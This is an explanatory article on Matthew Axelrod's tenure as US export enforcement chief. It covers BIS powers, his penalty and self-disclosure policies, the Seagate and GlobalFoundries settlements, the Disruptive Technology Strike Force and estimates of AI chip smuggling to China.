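# Matthew Axelrod as US Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, 2022–2025

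## What the export enforcement office does and how Axelrod set its priorities

Matthew S. Axelrod is an American lawyer who served as US Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement from 28 December 2021 to January 2025. He ran the enforcement side of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and licenses their export. Two months after he started, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced computer chips to China. BIS had many more rules to enforce and a small staff, so Axelrod concentrated that staff on the most dangerous technology and gave companies strong reasons to police their own exports.

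### What BIS controls

Officials call these goods "dual-use" items, a category that includes software and technical know-how as well as hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024), in its casebook *Don't Let This Happen to You!*, lists supercomputing, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing equipment among the fields they come from. BIS also controls firearms and some military items that once fell under the State Department. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which exports need a licence, based on the item's technical characteristics, destination country, recipient and intended use.

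In an interview on 24 February 2022, transcribed in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Event Recap* (2022), Axelrod showed viewers a circuit board to explain why such rules are hard to police. The board carried graphics processing units, chips that handle many pieces of data at once. These chips make the picture lifelike in a child's games console, but the Chinese government can also use them to build surveillance tools against the Uyghurs. Whether an exporter can lawfully sell a chip may therefore depend on the customer.

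The EAR also apply outside the United States. They bind a foreign company that re-exports an American item, and under the "foreign direct product rule" they can cover an item made abroad with American technology.

BIS splits this work in two (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Export Administration, under Thea Rozman Kendler, wrote the rules and handled licence applications, while Export Enforcement, under Axelrod, investigated breaches and checked where goods had gone.

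### Three offices and their powers

Three offices answered to Axelrod, according to the *Enforcement leadership* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One was the Office of Export Enforcement, whose special agents carry out investigations. Its name is close to Axelrod's title, but it had its own director, John D. Sonderman. The Office of Enforcement Analysis vets the foreign parties named in licence applications, develops leads for the agents and manages the officers BIS posts abroad. The Office of Antiboycott Compliance enforces separate rules that bar American companies from joining foreign boycotts the US government does not support, above all the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

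The agents have ordinary police powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls, the Commerce Department may issue subpoenas, search and seize shipments, run undercover investigations and make arrests. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it must show that the violator acted wilfully. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

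An administrative case stays inside the Commerce Department and does not require wilful intent, so BIS can bring one in many more circumstances. In July 2024 the maximum fine was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also deny a party its export privileges, which for a trading company may be worse than a fine. The party may then take no part in any transaction subject to the EAR, even for goods that normally need no licence, and other companies may not join it in one. BIS reported that its investigations led to 67 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2023, and that it completed 147 administrative export matters with civil penalties of about $303 million. One settlement, with the disk-drive maker Seagate, accounted for $300 million.

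As assistant secretary, Axelrod could issue temporary denial orders, one of the office's fastest tools. An order denies a party export privileges to stop a violation that is imminent or already under way, and the assistant secretary can issue it without first hearing from that party. It lasts 180 days, and the assistant secretary can renew it. If the party has a pattern of repeated violations, the order can run for up to a year.

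Axelrod only partly controlled the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides who goes on it. Licence applications for listed parties face a presumption of denial, though BIS grants some. In *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that May, Axelrod called the list a licensing tool rather than an enforcement one. But his analysts supplied the overwhelming majority of nominations, so the enforcement side had a large influence on which foreign companies could buy American technology.

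BIS learns of many possible breaches through voluntary self-disclosures, in which companies report themselves and receive a lower penalty. It also uses end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign company, either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have shipped, to confirm that the buyer and the stated use are real. Export control officers, who are BIS enforcement officers stationed abroad, carry out many of these visits. In the Silverado Policy Accelerator interview, Axelrod described a consignment of night-vision cameras that was supposedly going through Hong Kong to a NATO country. When BIS checked, the Hong Kong company knew nothing of the transaction, and the employee who had supposedly signed the paperwork did not work there. BIS believed that the cameras were destined for mainland China. Moving a controlled item to a forbidden user or country, often through a third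 country, is called diversion.

Such a check needs the host government's cooperation, and China had allowed none for more than two years when Axelrod changed the policy on 7 October 2022. The new policy gave a government 60 days to let a requested check go ahead. If it did not, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List, which obliges exporters to take extra precautions. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List. In his House testimony of December 2023, also titled *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), he reported more than 130 completed checks in China in the year after the change and credited the policy for them. The timing supports him, but it is less certain how much the visits could reveal, since BIS arranges them with the Chinese government. Sarah Stewart, who interviewed him for Silverado, had already suggested that giving notice might defeat the purpose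 of a check.

### A prosecutor takes the post

Axelrod came to export controls from criminal law, and he told Stewart that a decade earlier he had not known much about BIS. He had spent more than thirteen years at the Justice Department. As a federal prosecutor in Miami he helped convict two founders of the Cali Cartel, and from 2015 to 2017 he was principal associate deputy attorney general, one of the department's highest-ranking officials. He had also defended companies in government investigations as a law-firm partner.

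President Biden picked Axelrod for the Commerce post in 2021. Bloomberg's *Biden taps Obama Justice veteran for Commerce export-control job* linked the choice to the president's wish to limit China's access to advanced technology. The Senate confirmed him unanimously on 18 December 2021. He was the first Senate-confirmed holder of the office in more than five years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Confirms Export Enforcement Nominee* (2021), and he had already told Congress that he wanted to raise the profile of export enforcement through deterrence and large penalties. He left office in January 2025, as the Biden administration ended. By late February he had joined a law firm, according to Gibson Dunn's *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod* (2025).

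Russia invaded Ukraine on the day of the Silverado interview, and the United States responded with sweeping new controls on exports to Russia. Much of the enforcement problem that followed was diversion, in which front companies in third countries bought Western semiconductors and machine tools for Russian buyers, who wanted them for the war.

The chip controls made a second large demand on his staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains that the rules of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips domestically. A second package followed on 17 October 2023. According to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it added a limit on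 "performance density" to stop manufacturers from designing around the first threshold, and it required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. These licensing rules came from Kendler's side of BIS, and Axelrod's side was responsible for catching those who evaded them.

### The argument from scarcity

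Axelrod gave the fullest account of his reasoning in a speech to trade lawyers on 9 December 2024, a few weeks before he left, which BIS published as *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024). He compared the more than 32 million exports of dual-use items that the United States recorded in 2021 with the about 150 agents and 40 analysts he had to find the illegal ones.

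Dividing 32 million exports by 150 agents gives roughly 213,000 exports per agent a year, or more than 800 every working day. This estimate is crude because it combines exports from 2021 with staff from 2024 and, more importantly, because most shipments do not need an agent's attention. BIS receives about 40,000 licence applications a year, and even though one licence may cover several shipments, the great majority of the 32 million exports must have gone out without one, usually because the rules did not require it. The estimate also leaves out the work of the FBI, customs officers and other agencies. On the other hand, it does not count goods that foreign buyers re-export after they leave the United States, which Axelrod's agents also had to investigate.

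So the ratio is a poor guide to how many dangerous shipments the agents missed, but it does show that BIS could not find them by inspecting exports indiscriminately. BIS completed 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, about one for every 21,000 exports at the 2021 level, and those checks are useful only if analysts choose the right targets.

Axelrod concluded that the choice of cases mattered a great deal, because with so few agents, opening one investigation meant not opening another. He also concluded that investigation alone could not protect the technology, because the item had usually reached its user by the time BIS punished a violator. He therefore set three aims, which he called the three "Ps": prioritized enforcement, profile and partnerships. In the December speech, he said he had announced them to his staff on his first day. The Silverado Policy Accelerator transcript largely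 supports this, since it shows him listing the same three in his seventh week, before the new Russia controls and well before the chip rules. He named prioritized enforcement last then and called it perhaps the most important.

Axelrod wanted to raise the office's profile. He reasoned that if companies knew what BIS did and feared the consequences of a violation, they would spend more on compliance and stop illegal shipments that agents would never have seen. He gave eighteen formal speeches in three years, and his changes to the policies on penalties and self-disclosure served the same purpose.

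The office used partnerships to draw on other agencies' staff and data. In a March 2024 speech, *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2024), Axelrod said his agents worked nearly 40% of their major cases jointly with Homeland Security Investigations, a much larger agency. The best-known partnership was the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, launched with the Justice Department in February 2023. Another, with the National Security Agency, produced a system for screening foreign parties to licence applications against intelligence records. The system went live in October 2024 and could screen all 40,000 applications a year, up from the roughly 800 that BIS had screened by hand.

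More data also meant more reports for analysts to read, and a smaller share of them proved useful. Banks file reports of suspicious transactions with the Treasury Department, and in 2022 BIS and the Treasury gave banks a label to mark suspected evasion of the Russia controls. By December 2023 BIS had reviewed over 500 labelled reports and made some use of nearly a fifth. A year later, with a second label in use for evasion worldwide, BIS had reviewed over 1,400 and used just over 160, or about 11%.

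### Counting the priority cases

Axelrod changed what BIS measured so he could see whether his staff were working on the priorities. He announced the new measure on 12 October 2023, and it applied from the start of fiscal year 2024 that month. BIS drew up internal lists of the items, end users and end uses that concerned it most. The items included the advanced technologies the Strike Force focused on. The end users included hostile military and intelligence agencies, and the end uses included weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. A case or lead counted if it involved anything on these lists. For the first time, every manager's annual performance plan included a component on how well the office's investigations, or its analysts' leads, matched these priorities.

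The office had good reason to look at users and uses as well as items. Axelrod had told Stewart that a missile can depend on an inexpensive part, and that BIS cared about some components too ordinary to have a specific export classification. If the office had ranked cases only by how sophisticated the technology was, it would have missed these components.

In the December 2024 speech, Axelrod reported that the share of cases involving a priority had risen in a year from 70% to more than 85%, and that more than 95% of leads now involved one. "And it's working," he said. The figures deserve some caution because BIS chose the categories and counted the results itself, and the managers whose reviews depended on matching work to priorities had a reason to find matches. The categories are also broad, and much trade with China or Russia could plausibly involve military modernization. Axelrod had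 described the purpose as matching priorities to how his staff spent their time, but the published percentages count cases, so a case that takes a week counts as much as one that takes three years.

A higher share also does not necessarily mean more priority cases, and Axelrod gave no totals. An office with 70 priority cases out of 100 could pass 85% by dropping 18 of the other 30, without opening any new investigations. That would still fit his argument, since it frees agents for more important work, but we would need to know how they used the time.

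## Axelrod's case for heavier penalties and self-disclosure, and the objections

Most exporters would never meet a BIS agent, so Axelrod also wanted companies to expect fines larger than the profit from an illegal sale, and to report the violations they found. He changed the policies on penalties and voluntary self-disclosure several times between June 2022 and September 2024. Trade lawyers warned that harsher treatment might discourage companies from disclosing violations.

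Axelrod argued for higher fines in a speech to an export-control conference in May 2022. When fines are low, he said, a company may decide to risk one rather than pay for compliance systems or turn down revenue. A fine must therefore be much larger than what the illegal sale earns, because the company pays it only if BIS catches the violation. Suppose a sale earns $1 million and the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $10 million for the company to expect to lose money on the sale.

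Axelrod also argued that enforcement was a matter of fairness. If one company refuses an illegal sale and a competitor makes it, the honest company loses business, and he thought BIS owed it to honest companies to pursue the violators. He thought administrative penalties suited this purpose because they could hurt a company almost as much as a criminal conviction. According to GRIP's *Commerce's Axelrod outlines higher export-control violation penalties, self-disclosure incentives*, he told companies that some fines could approach those under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials.

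### The changes of June 2022

Axelrod first changed when BIS published charging letters, which set out its formal allegations. BIS had kept them private until a case ended, often years later. From 2 June 2022 it published them as soon as it filed them with an administrative law judge. Four days later it publicly charged the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich with illegally exporting two aircraft worth about $400 million. BIS could still send a company a private draft first, which left room to negotiate before any public accusation.

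On 30 June Axelrod sent his staff a memo with four more changes, which he explained in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). He raised penalties without changing the regulations. The existing guidelines allowed much larger fines in "egregious" (particularly serious) cases, and he told staff to apply that label in every case that deserved it. He also told them to apply aggravating factors, such as wilfulness or harm to national security, as consistently as mitigating ones.

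The memo also ended "no admit, no deny" settlements, in which a company paid a reduced penalty without admitting anything. A company now had to admit the facts to get the reduction, so that others could learn what it had done wrong.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would offer settlements without a fine for violations that deserved more than a warning letter but had done no serious harm to national security. The violator would accept a suspended denial order, under which it keeps its export privileges as long as it meets conditions such as training. BIS's *First Non-Monetary Administrative Resolution Reached Under New Enforcement Policies* (2022) describes the first such settlement, with Luis Fernando Gracia, an Arizona businessman who admitted his part in an attempt to send ballistic helmets and rifle scopes to Mexico without a licence. He received a two-year suspended denial order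 and had to audit his company's compliance and complete a training course.

The last change divided voluntary self-disclosures into two tracks. BIS would answer minor ones within 60 days of the final submission, with a warning letter or a no-action letter. It would assign an agent and a lawyer to each of the more serious ones, and in the most serious cases the Justice Department would also assign a lawyer.

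Some exporters found this alarming. That October, Axelrod replied that the new process was "not meant to be scary" and would save agents' time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Hoping New Enforcement Policies Clear Case Backlog, Official Says* (2022). He added that most disclosures led to little or no penalty.

### Making silence costly

Until April 2023, a company that found a serious violation and did not report it lost only the discount on its fine for disclosure. In a memo of 18 April, which WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* reproduces at length, Axelrod announced that BIS would also treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which could increase the fine.

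The new factor applied only to violations a company had discovered, which could have made some companies less eager to look. The guidelines partly offset this by also letting BIS count wilful blindness and a weak compliance programme against a company.

The same memo offered credit for reporting others. If a company's tip led to an enforcement action, BIS would treat the tip as a mitigating factor in any later case against that company, even an unrelated one. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out in *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* that Axelrod had not said how much the credit was worth or how long it would last. Still, a company thinking of hiding a violation now had to consider whether a competitor might report it.

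On 16 January 2024 Axelrod made it easier for companies to disclose minor violations, such as losing records in a flood. Companies had usually reviewed five years of transactions for every disclosure and sent BIS the supporting documents. For minor violations, they could now send a short account and skip the five-year review unless BIS asked for it. They could also report a quarter's minor violations in one submission.

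Sandberg-Zakian, Shah and Carlson (2024), in *Exporters Should Approach Self-Disclosure With Caution*, describe another benefit. The EAR bar people from almost any dealing with an item they know was exported illegally, including storing or servicing it, so a company that discovers a violation may have to suspend part of its business. Axelrod's office promised to help speed up decisions on requests to resume.

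BIS wrote these policies into its regulations on 16 September 2024 and changed how it calculated fines. It also hired its first Chief of Corporate Enforcement, whose job, Axelrod said that December, was to help advance major investigations of companies.

### How BIS calculates a fine

In a settlement, BIS first sets a base penalty for each violation, based on whether the case is egregious and whether the company disclosed the violation. It then raises or lowers the penalty for aggravating and mitigating factors. The final penalty cannot exceed the statutory maximum, which for a large transaction is twice the transaction's value.

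The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) illustrates the change with a transaction worth $100 million. Extending that example to all four kinds of case gives these base penalties:

| Type of case | Before 16 September 2024 | From 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $125,000 | Up to $50 million |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $250,000 | Up to $100 million |
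| Egregious, disclosed | Up to $100 million | Up to $100 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |

The old penalty caps in cases that were not egregious illustrated Axelrod's complaint. A company expecting a $100 million sale had little reason to worry about a base penalty of $250,000. After BIS removed the caps, disclosure could save such a company up to $50 million rather than $125,000. However, a company that reported itself also faced a far larger possible fine than before.

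For small transactions, the label "egregious" matters more than the caps. If a company discloses a $10,000 violation, the base penalty is at most $5,000 in an ordinary case and at most $182,496, half the statutory maximum, in an egregious one. Sandberg-Zakian, Hulnick and Johnson (2022) warned in *Disclosure Strategy After BIS Export Control Policy Update* that the label could endanger the whole business of a company with many small transactions.

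BIS also gave itself more discretion by removing the percentages that the old guidelines had attached to some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first offence. It said the percentages had led companies to expect discounts they might not deserve. Without them, a company deciding whether to report could no longer estimate its fine as closely.

### Seagate and GlobalFoundries

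In Axelrod's two best-known corporate cases, BIS fined one company much more heavily than the other. BIS announced the first case, against the American disk-drive maker Seagate, on 19 April 2023, the day after the memo on non-disclosure.

In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to many foreign-made items bound for Huawei, a Chinese technology company already on the Entity List. Seagate's only two competitors in hard disk drives stopped selling to Huawei, according to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (BIS, 2023). Seagate announced that it would continue, and became Huawei's only supplier. Over the next year or so it supplied about 7.4 million drives worth $1.10 billion. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC* lists 429 alleged violations.

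BIS did not credit Seagate with a voluntary self-disclosure. In October 2022 the company still maintained that its drives fell outside the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily. The $300 million fine was about 27% of the value shipped. Seagate also had to undergo audits and received a five-year suspended denial order.

BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales, so it met Axelrod's basic test. It is less clear that the fine was large enough to deter other companies, because a seller that expected the same fine but thought its chance of being caught was well below one half could still have expected to profit financially. Seagate could also pay over five years, which reduced the fine's real cost.

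GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer based in New York State, paid much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) lists 74 shipments of silicon wafers, worth $17.1 million, that the company sent to SJ Semiconductor between February 2021 and October 2022. SJ Semiconductor is a Chinese company that tests and packages chips. The US government had put it on the Entity List in December 2020 because of its ties to the chipmaker SMIC. GlobalFoundries disclosed the shipments in April and November 2023. The $500,000 fine, announced in the bureau's *BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries For 74 Shipments* (2024), was about 2.9% of the shipments' value.

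As a share of the goods shipped, Seagate's fine was about nine times as heavy as GlobalFoundries'. BIS attributed the reduction for GlobalFoundries to its disclosure, its cooperation and the steps it took to fix the problem. But under the guidelines, disclosure alone only halves the ceiling on the base penalty. If we apply the old cap to each of the 74 shipments and assume the case was not egregious, the base penalty for a company that disclosed comes to about $3.8 million. Under the new guidelines it could have reached $8.6 million. BIS settled for far less than either figure, so other factors must have reduced the fine substantially.

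The most obvious difference is what each company knew. According to Paul, Weiss, Seagate had misread the rule and examined only the last stage of its manufacturing process. But in January 2021 a supplier warned Seagate that equipment in its factories could bring the drives under the rule, and Seagate then increased its sales. GlobalFoundries made a data-entry mistake before SJ Semiconductor was on the Entity List. Its software checked the name of the customer that had ordered the wafers but not the company receiving them.

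GlobalFoundries had entered SJ Semiconductor correctly for a second customer, so the software blocked those shipments. The company then applied for a licence, which BIS granted. This supports the claim of an honest mistake. It also suggests that BIS might have licensed the other shipments, which the guidelines count in a company's favour. The wafers were subject to only light controls, and Seagate's shipments were worth about 65 times as much. But SJ Semiconductor's name appeared in the address field for all 74 shipments, and GlobalFoundries missed it for twenty months.

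A later settlement with Bosch, the German engineering company, is closer to Seagate's because it involved the same buyer and the same kind of rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Bosch had sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72.4 million of sensors and software. Bosch disclosed the sales, cooperated, and paid $36.2 million, half their value. That is nearly twice Seagate's rate and matches the new ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case. Bosch might have paid more without disclosing, but a company comparing these settlements could not count on disclosure to keep its fine small.

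### Why lawyers expected some companies to keep quiet

Companies report violations because BIS usually fines them nothing when they do. The law firm Troutman describes the companies that BIS has fined after a voluntary disclosure as a small group, mostly in high-priority national security cases. If disclosure halved the fine and BIS fined every company that came forward, reporting would save money only when the chance of detection was above one half. If BIS instead fined one in twenty of those companies, reporting would save money whenever the chance of detection was above one in forty, leaving aside legal fees and other costs.

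The lawyers objected that Axelrod had made a bad outcome more likely for companies with serious violations to report, and had added consequences besides the fine. David Ring and Sean Koehler, of the firm Wiggin and Dana, argued in Export Compliance Manager in the summer of 2022 that companies treated disclosure as part of putting things right and expected serious punishment only in the worst cases. If a matter that once ended in a warning letter might now end in a public admission and a suspended denial order, a company might hesitate to disclose it and gamble that an overstretched BIS would never notice.

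This objection rests largely on the threat of prosecution. A disclosure to BIS earns no credit under the Justice Department's separate programme, but prosecutors there could still read it. Ring and Koehler had seen companies bear great costs when agents searched them over allegations that prosecutors later dropped. In their 2022 article, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues suggested that companies might want to investigate more thoroughly before notifying BIS. That could delay disclosures, even if it did not reduce their number, and give BIS less chance of stopping goods already on their way.

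Under the simpler process of January 2024, a company could send the short form only if it saw no aggravating factors, but BIS might disagree. Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues warned that BIS might then demand a full account, or even reopen a closed case. A company that sent a full account to be safe might seem to concede that the violation was serious.

Ring and Koehler also doubted that BIS could insist on admissions. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, attempted something similar, only 2% of cases brought under the new policy produced an admission, according to a study they cited. Gracia and Seagate did admit the conduct in their settlements, but Seagate also said it had believed it was complying when it made the sales (quoted in WorldECR, 2023). A company could therefore admit the facts BIS required without conceding that it had knowingly broken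 the law.

### Whether companies reported more

Axelrod answered that serious disclosures had gone up. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement* (2024), he reported nearly 80% more disclosures of potentially serious violations in fiscal year 2023 than in 2022. In December 2024, he reported that they had risen nearly 70% from the 18 months before "the policy announcement" to the 18 months after it. Industry tips also produced about 20% more leads in the year after April 2023 than in the year before.

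These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the lawyers' prediction, that serious disclosures would fall, but much weaker evidence that Axelrod's policies caused the rise. He gave only percentages, and an 80% increase could mean going from 10 disclosures to 18 or from 100 to 180. BIS received about 400 disclosures of all kinds in 2021. BIS also decided which disclosures were serious, and it began sorting them into two tracks only in June 2022.

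The dates are also a problem, because fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022 and was more than half over when Axelrod announced the April policy. He did not say which announcement the 18-month comparison used, but April 2023 fits best, since 18 months from then ended shortly before his speech. If serious disclosures had been steady until that April and then jumped by 70%, the fiscal 2023 total would have been only about 32% higher than the fiscal 2022 total. For the increase to reach 80%, disclosures must have started rising before April, or surged after the announcement and then fallen back.

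An earlier start could reflect the June 2022 memo. Yet Axelrod wrote in April 2023 that the total number of disclosures had not changed materially since the memo, though serious ones could have risen while minor ones fell. Companies also had many more rules they could break, because the government had added rules on Russia from February 2022 and on chips from that October. In *Export Enforcement*, its review of 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 519 additions to the Entity List that year, the most ever. Each addition could make it unlawful to supply an existing customer, as SJ Semiconductor's listing had for GlobalFoundries.

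Outreach may also have had an effect. By the end of June 2022, agents had visited more than 500 American companies with a history of exporting to Russia, and some of these companies may have found violations because an agent had explained the new rules. That would be to Axelrod's credit, but it would not be much evidence that heavier penalties worked. Companies can also report violations long after they occur. GlobalFoundries first came forward more than two years after its first unlawful shipment, and ten days before Axelrod announced that failing to disclose a violation would count against a company.

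A before-and-after count of disclosures combines the effects of all these causes. It also cannot rule out that the lawyers were partly right, because nobody knows how many serious violations companies found and kept to themselves. If that number doubled while disclosures rose by 80%, companies reported a smaller share of the violations they found than before. Sanctions disclosures to the Treasury Department would be a useful comparison, since the Russia measures created new obligations there too but Axelrod's penalty policy did not apply. A much larger rise at BIS than at the Treasury would be better evidence that his policy persuaded companies to report.

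## The strike force and the effort against chip diversion

Fines and self-disclosure work on companies that want to obey the law. Smugglers who set up front companies do not report themselves, so BIS needed agents and prosecutors to catch them. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments launched on 16 February 2023, brought the two together. (Axelrod's December 2024 speech puts the launch in February 2022, a year too early.)

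### How the Strike Force worked

Axelrod co-led the Strike Force with Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division. The Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* lists the technologies they most wanted to protect, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biosciences. An adversary could use these to design weapons, speed up military decisions or break encryption.

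Agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations built cases with federal prosecutors in local teams, or "cells". An interagency team of analysts in Washington supported all the cells. According to *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*, the analysts looked for gaps in enforcement and helped set priorities.

The Strike Force began with 14 US Attorneys' Offices, the Justice Department's local prosecuting offices, in 12 metropolitan regions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* (2024) records that Axelrod and Olsen added three more regions and the Defense Department's criminal investigators in February 2024. By March, Axelrod counted 17 locations.

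It is unclear whether the Strike Force continued after January 2025. The Justice Department disbanded a separate group, Task Force KleptoCapture, in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). KleptoCapture pursued the assets of Russian oligarchs and had worked on many of the Strike Force's cases, according to the law firm Steptoe, so the Strike Force lost a partner. The Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* is now labelled "archived content", but this does not mean that the department closed the programme. The agencies behind the Strike Force have continued to bring similar cases, some of them much larger.

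### What the cases were about

Prosecutors charged 14 Strike Force cases in the first year and 25 by December 2024. Axelrod called the total a 50% increase on the prior two years, which implies about 17 comparable cases in that period. The Strike Force may not have caused all of the increase. Steptoe found that the first five cases generally came from investigations that predated the Strike Force, and without those five the increase would be about 20%. Prosecutors also had many more violations to charge because of the Russia controls of 2022.

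Olsen's and Steptoe's descriptions make it possible to sort the first 14 cases by destination:

| Destination | Cases | What the defendants allegedly sent, sold or stole |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 9 | Semiconductors and other microelectronics, aircraft parts, military tactical equipment, quantum cryptography |
| China | 3 | Source code for self-driving cars and automated manufacturing, missile-detection designs |
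| Iran | 2 | Materials for weapons of mass destruction, parts for drones and ballistic missiles |

The third China case is probably the same in both accounts. Steptoe mentions a theft of military technical data without naming a destination, and Axelrod described a theft of missile-detection blueprints in support of China.

Olsen and Axelrod announced the first five cases together on 16 May 2023. One concerned Serniya, a Russian machinery wholesaler that, according to the US government, ran a procurement network for Russian intelligence. In another, the defendants allegedly supplied civilian aircraft parts to Russian airlines. BIS also issued a temporary denial order against the people involved, the exporter and the freight forwarder. In the Iranian case, a Chinese national allegedly tried to sell weapons materials through two Chinese companies already under US sanctions.

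The remaining two defendants were former software engineers accused of stealing source code from American companies to market it to Chinese competitors. Prosecutors charged both with theft of trade secrets. Only two of the five cases included charges under the main export-control statute.

A better-known case followed in March 2024, when prosecutors indicted a Chinese national for allegedly trying to steal hundreds of confidential files about artificial intelligence from Google. This case concerned AI directly, but it involved information rather than chips.

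Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco had called AI the Strike Force's top enforcement priority, but neither Olsen nor Steptoe described any of the first 14 cases as involving the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Axelrod mentioned no such case in his March or December 2024 speech. In the closest case, a Chinese national who had illegally exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List pleaded guilty in October 2024.

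Timing may explain much of the gap. The United States restricted these chips only in October 2022, and Nvidia's H100, the chip involved in most later smuggling cases, came out in March 2023. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites press reports from 2023 that described smugglers moving tens of chips at a time. Cases against front companies can take years to build, so investigations that began when the trade grew in 2024 would probably not have produced charges before Axelrod left.

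### Letters, banks and allies

Axelrod preferred to stop diversion before goods left the country, which meant telling exporters which customers to avoid. In 2023, BIS began sending American companies "red flag" letters naming customers that, according to customs data, were still exporting to Russia.

In early 2024 BIS sent a much longer list to the manufacturers and distributors whose products kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones. Axelrod said that more than 20 American companies had each received the names of over 600 foreign parties. These parties were in third countries and had continued to sell dual-use items to Russia, and BIS asked the companies to voluntarily stop supplying them. The letters did not make sales to these parties illegal, but a company that ignored one would find it harder to claim later that it had not known the risk.

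BIS also acted against shell companies, which smugglers can replace as soon as an exporter learns to avoid one. It put 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List because they housed hundreds of shell companies, which had diverted more than $130 million of high-priority items to Russia. An exporter could then be wary of a new company at one of these addresses even if the company itself was not on any list. One smuggler, the Russian national Maxim Marchenko, bought military-grade microelectronics through several Hong Kong shell companies. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2024.

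These measures depended on evidence that BIS could get about Russia but not about China. Data companies sold records of Russian imports, and Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian weapons with American parts inside. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar incentive to collect such evidence. A smuggled AI chip may only ever be used in a Chinese data centre that American investigators cannot enter.

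The guidance for shippers and banks was broader. In March 2024 BIS published warning signs for freight forwarders, which arrange transport for exporters, and later guidance for banks. The reports that banks labelled for BIS could also concern chips for China. BIS counted a report as useful if it gave agents a new lead, advanced an existing case or supported an Entity List nomination. It used just over 100 of the first 700 or so reports and about 60 of the next 700.

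Axelrod also set up three networks through which allied governments could share information about enforcement:

- The G7 countries and the European Commission formed a working group in 2023 and later published joint guidance on Russian evasion.
- The "Export Enforcement Five" joined the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and concentrated on the parts Russia needed for its war.
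- The Disruptive Technology Protection Network, launched with Japan and South Korea in April 2024, covered advanced technology more generally.

Cooperation with allies helped in cases involving Russia. Latvian authorities, for example, helped prosecutors obtain a guilty plea from a Latvian who had tried to smuggle a jig grinder from Connecticut to Russia. A jig grinder is a precision machine tool with nuclear uses.

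Allies were likely to help less with controls on AI chips than with those on Russia. Some 39 countries had imposed controls on Russia similar to the American ones, but Steptoe thought it would probably be impossible to persuade most allies to match American controls on disruptive technologies, and a government has less reason to stop a shipment that its own law allows. Malaysia and Singapore, which appear repeatedly in reports of AI chip smuggling, belonged to none of the three networks.

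Against China, Axelrod's office relied more on the Entity List and on fines. The Strike Force nominated more than 20 parties to the list for their part in Chinese AI and quantum programmes. Besides fining Seagate and GlobalFoundries, BIS fined a Pennsylvania company nearly $6 million for supplying parties tied to China's hypersonic, drone and military electronics programmes. These actions could discourage exporters from supplying Chinese companies they knew about, but did much less to stop them from selling to a new Malaysian company that was secretly buying for China.

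### How many AI chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist describe such a purchase, citing the technology news outlet *The Information*. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect the chips. Some weeks later the chips left for China. An exporter checking the buyer's name would have found nothing wrong, and an inspector who visited before the chips left would have seen them in place.

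In their paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They modelled two smuggling routes, breaking each into factors such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each handled in a year. They took the values from press reports and online listings, then weighted the routes by probability and combined them.

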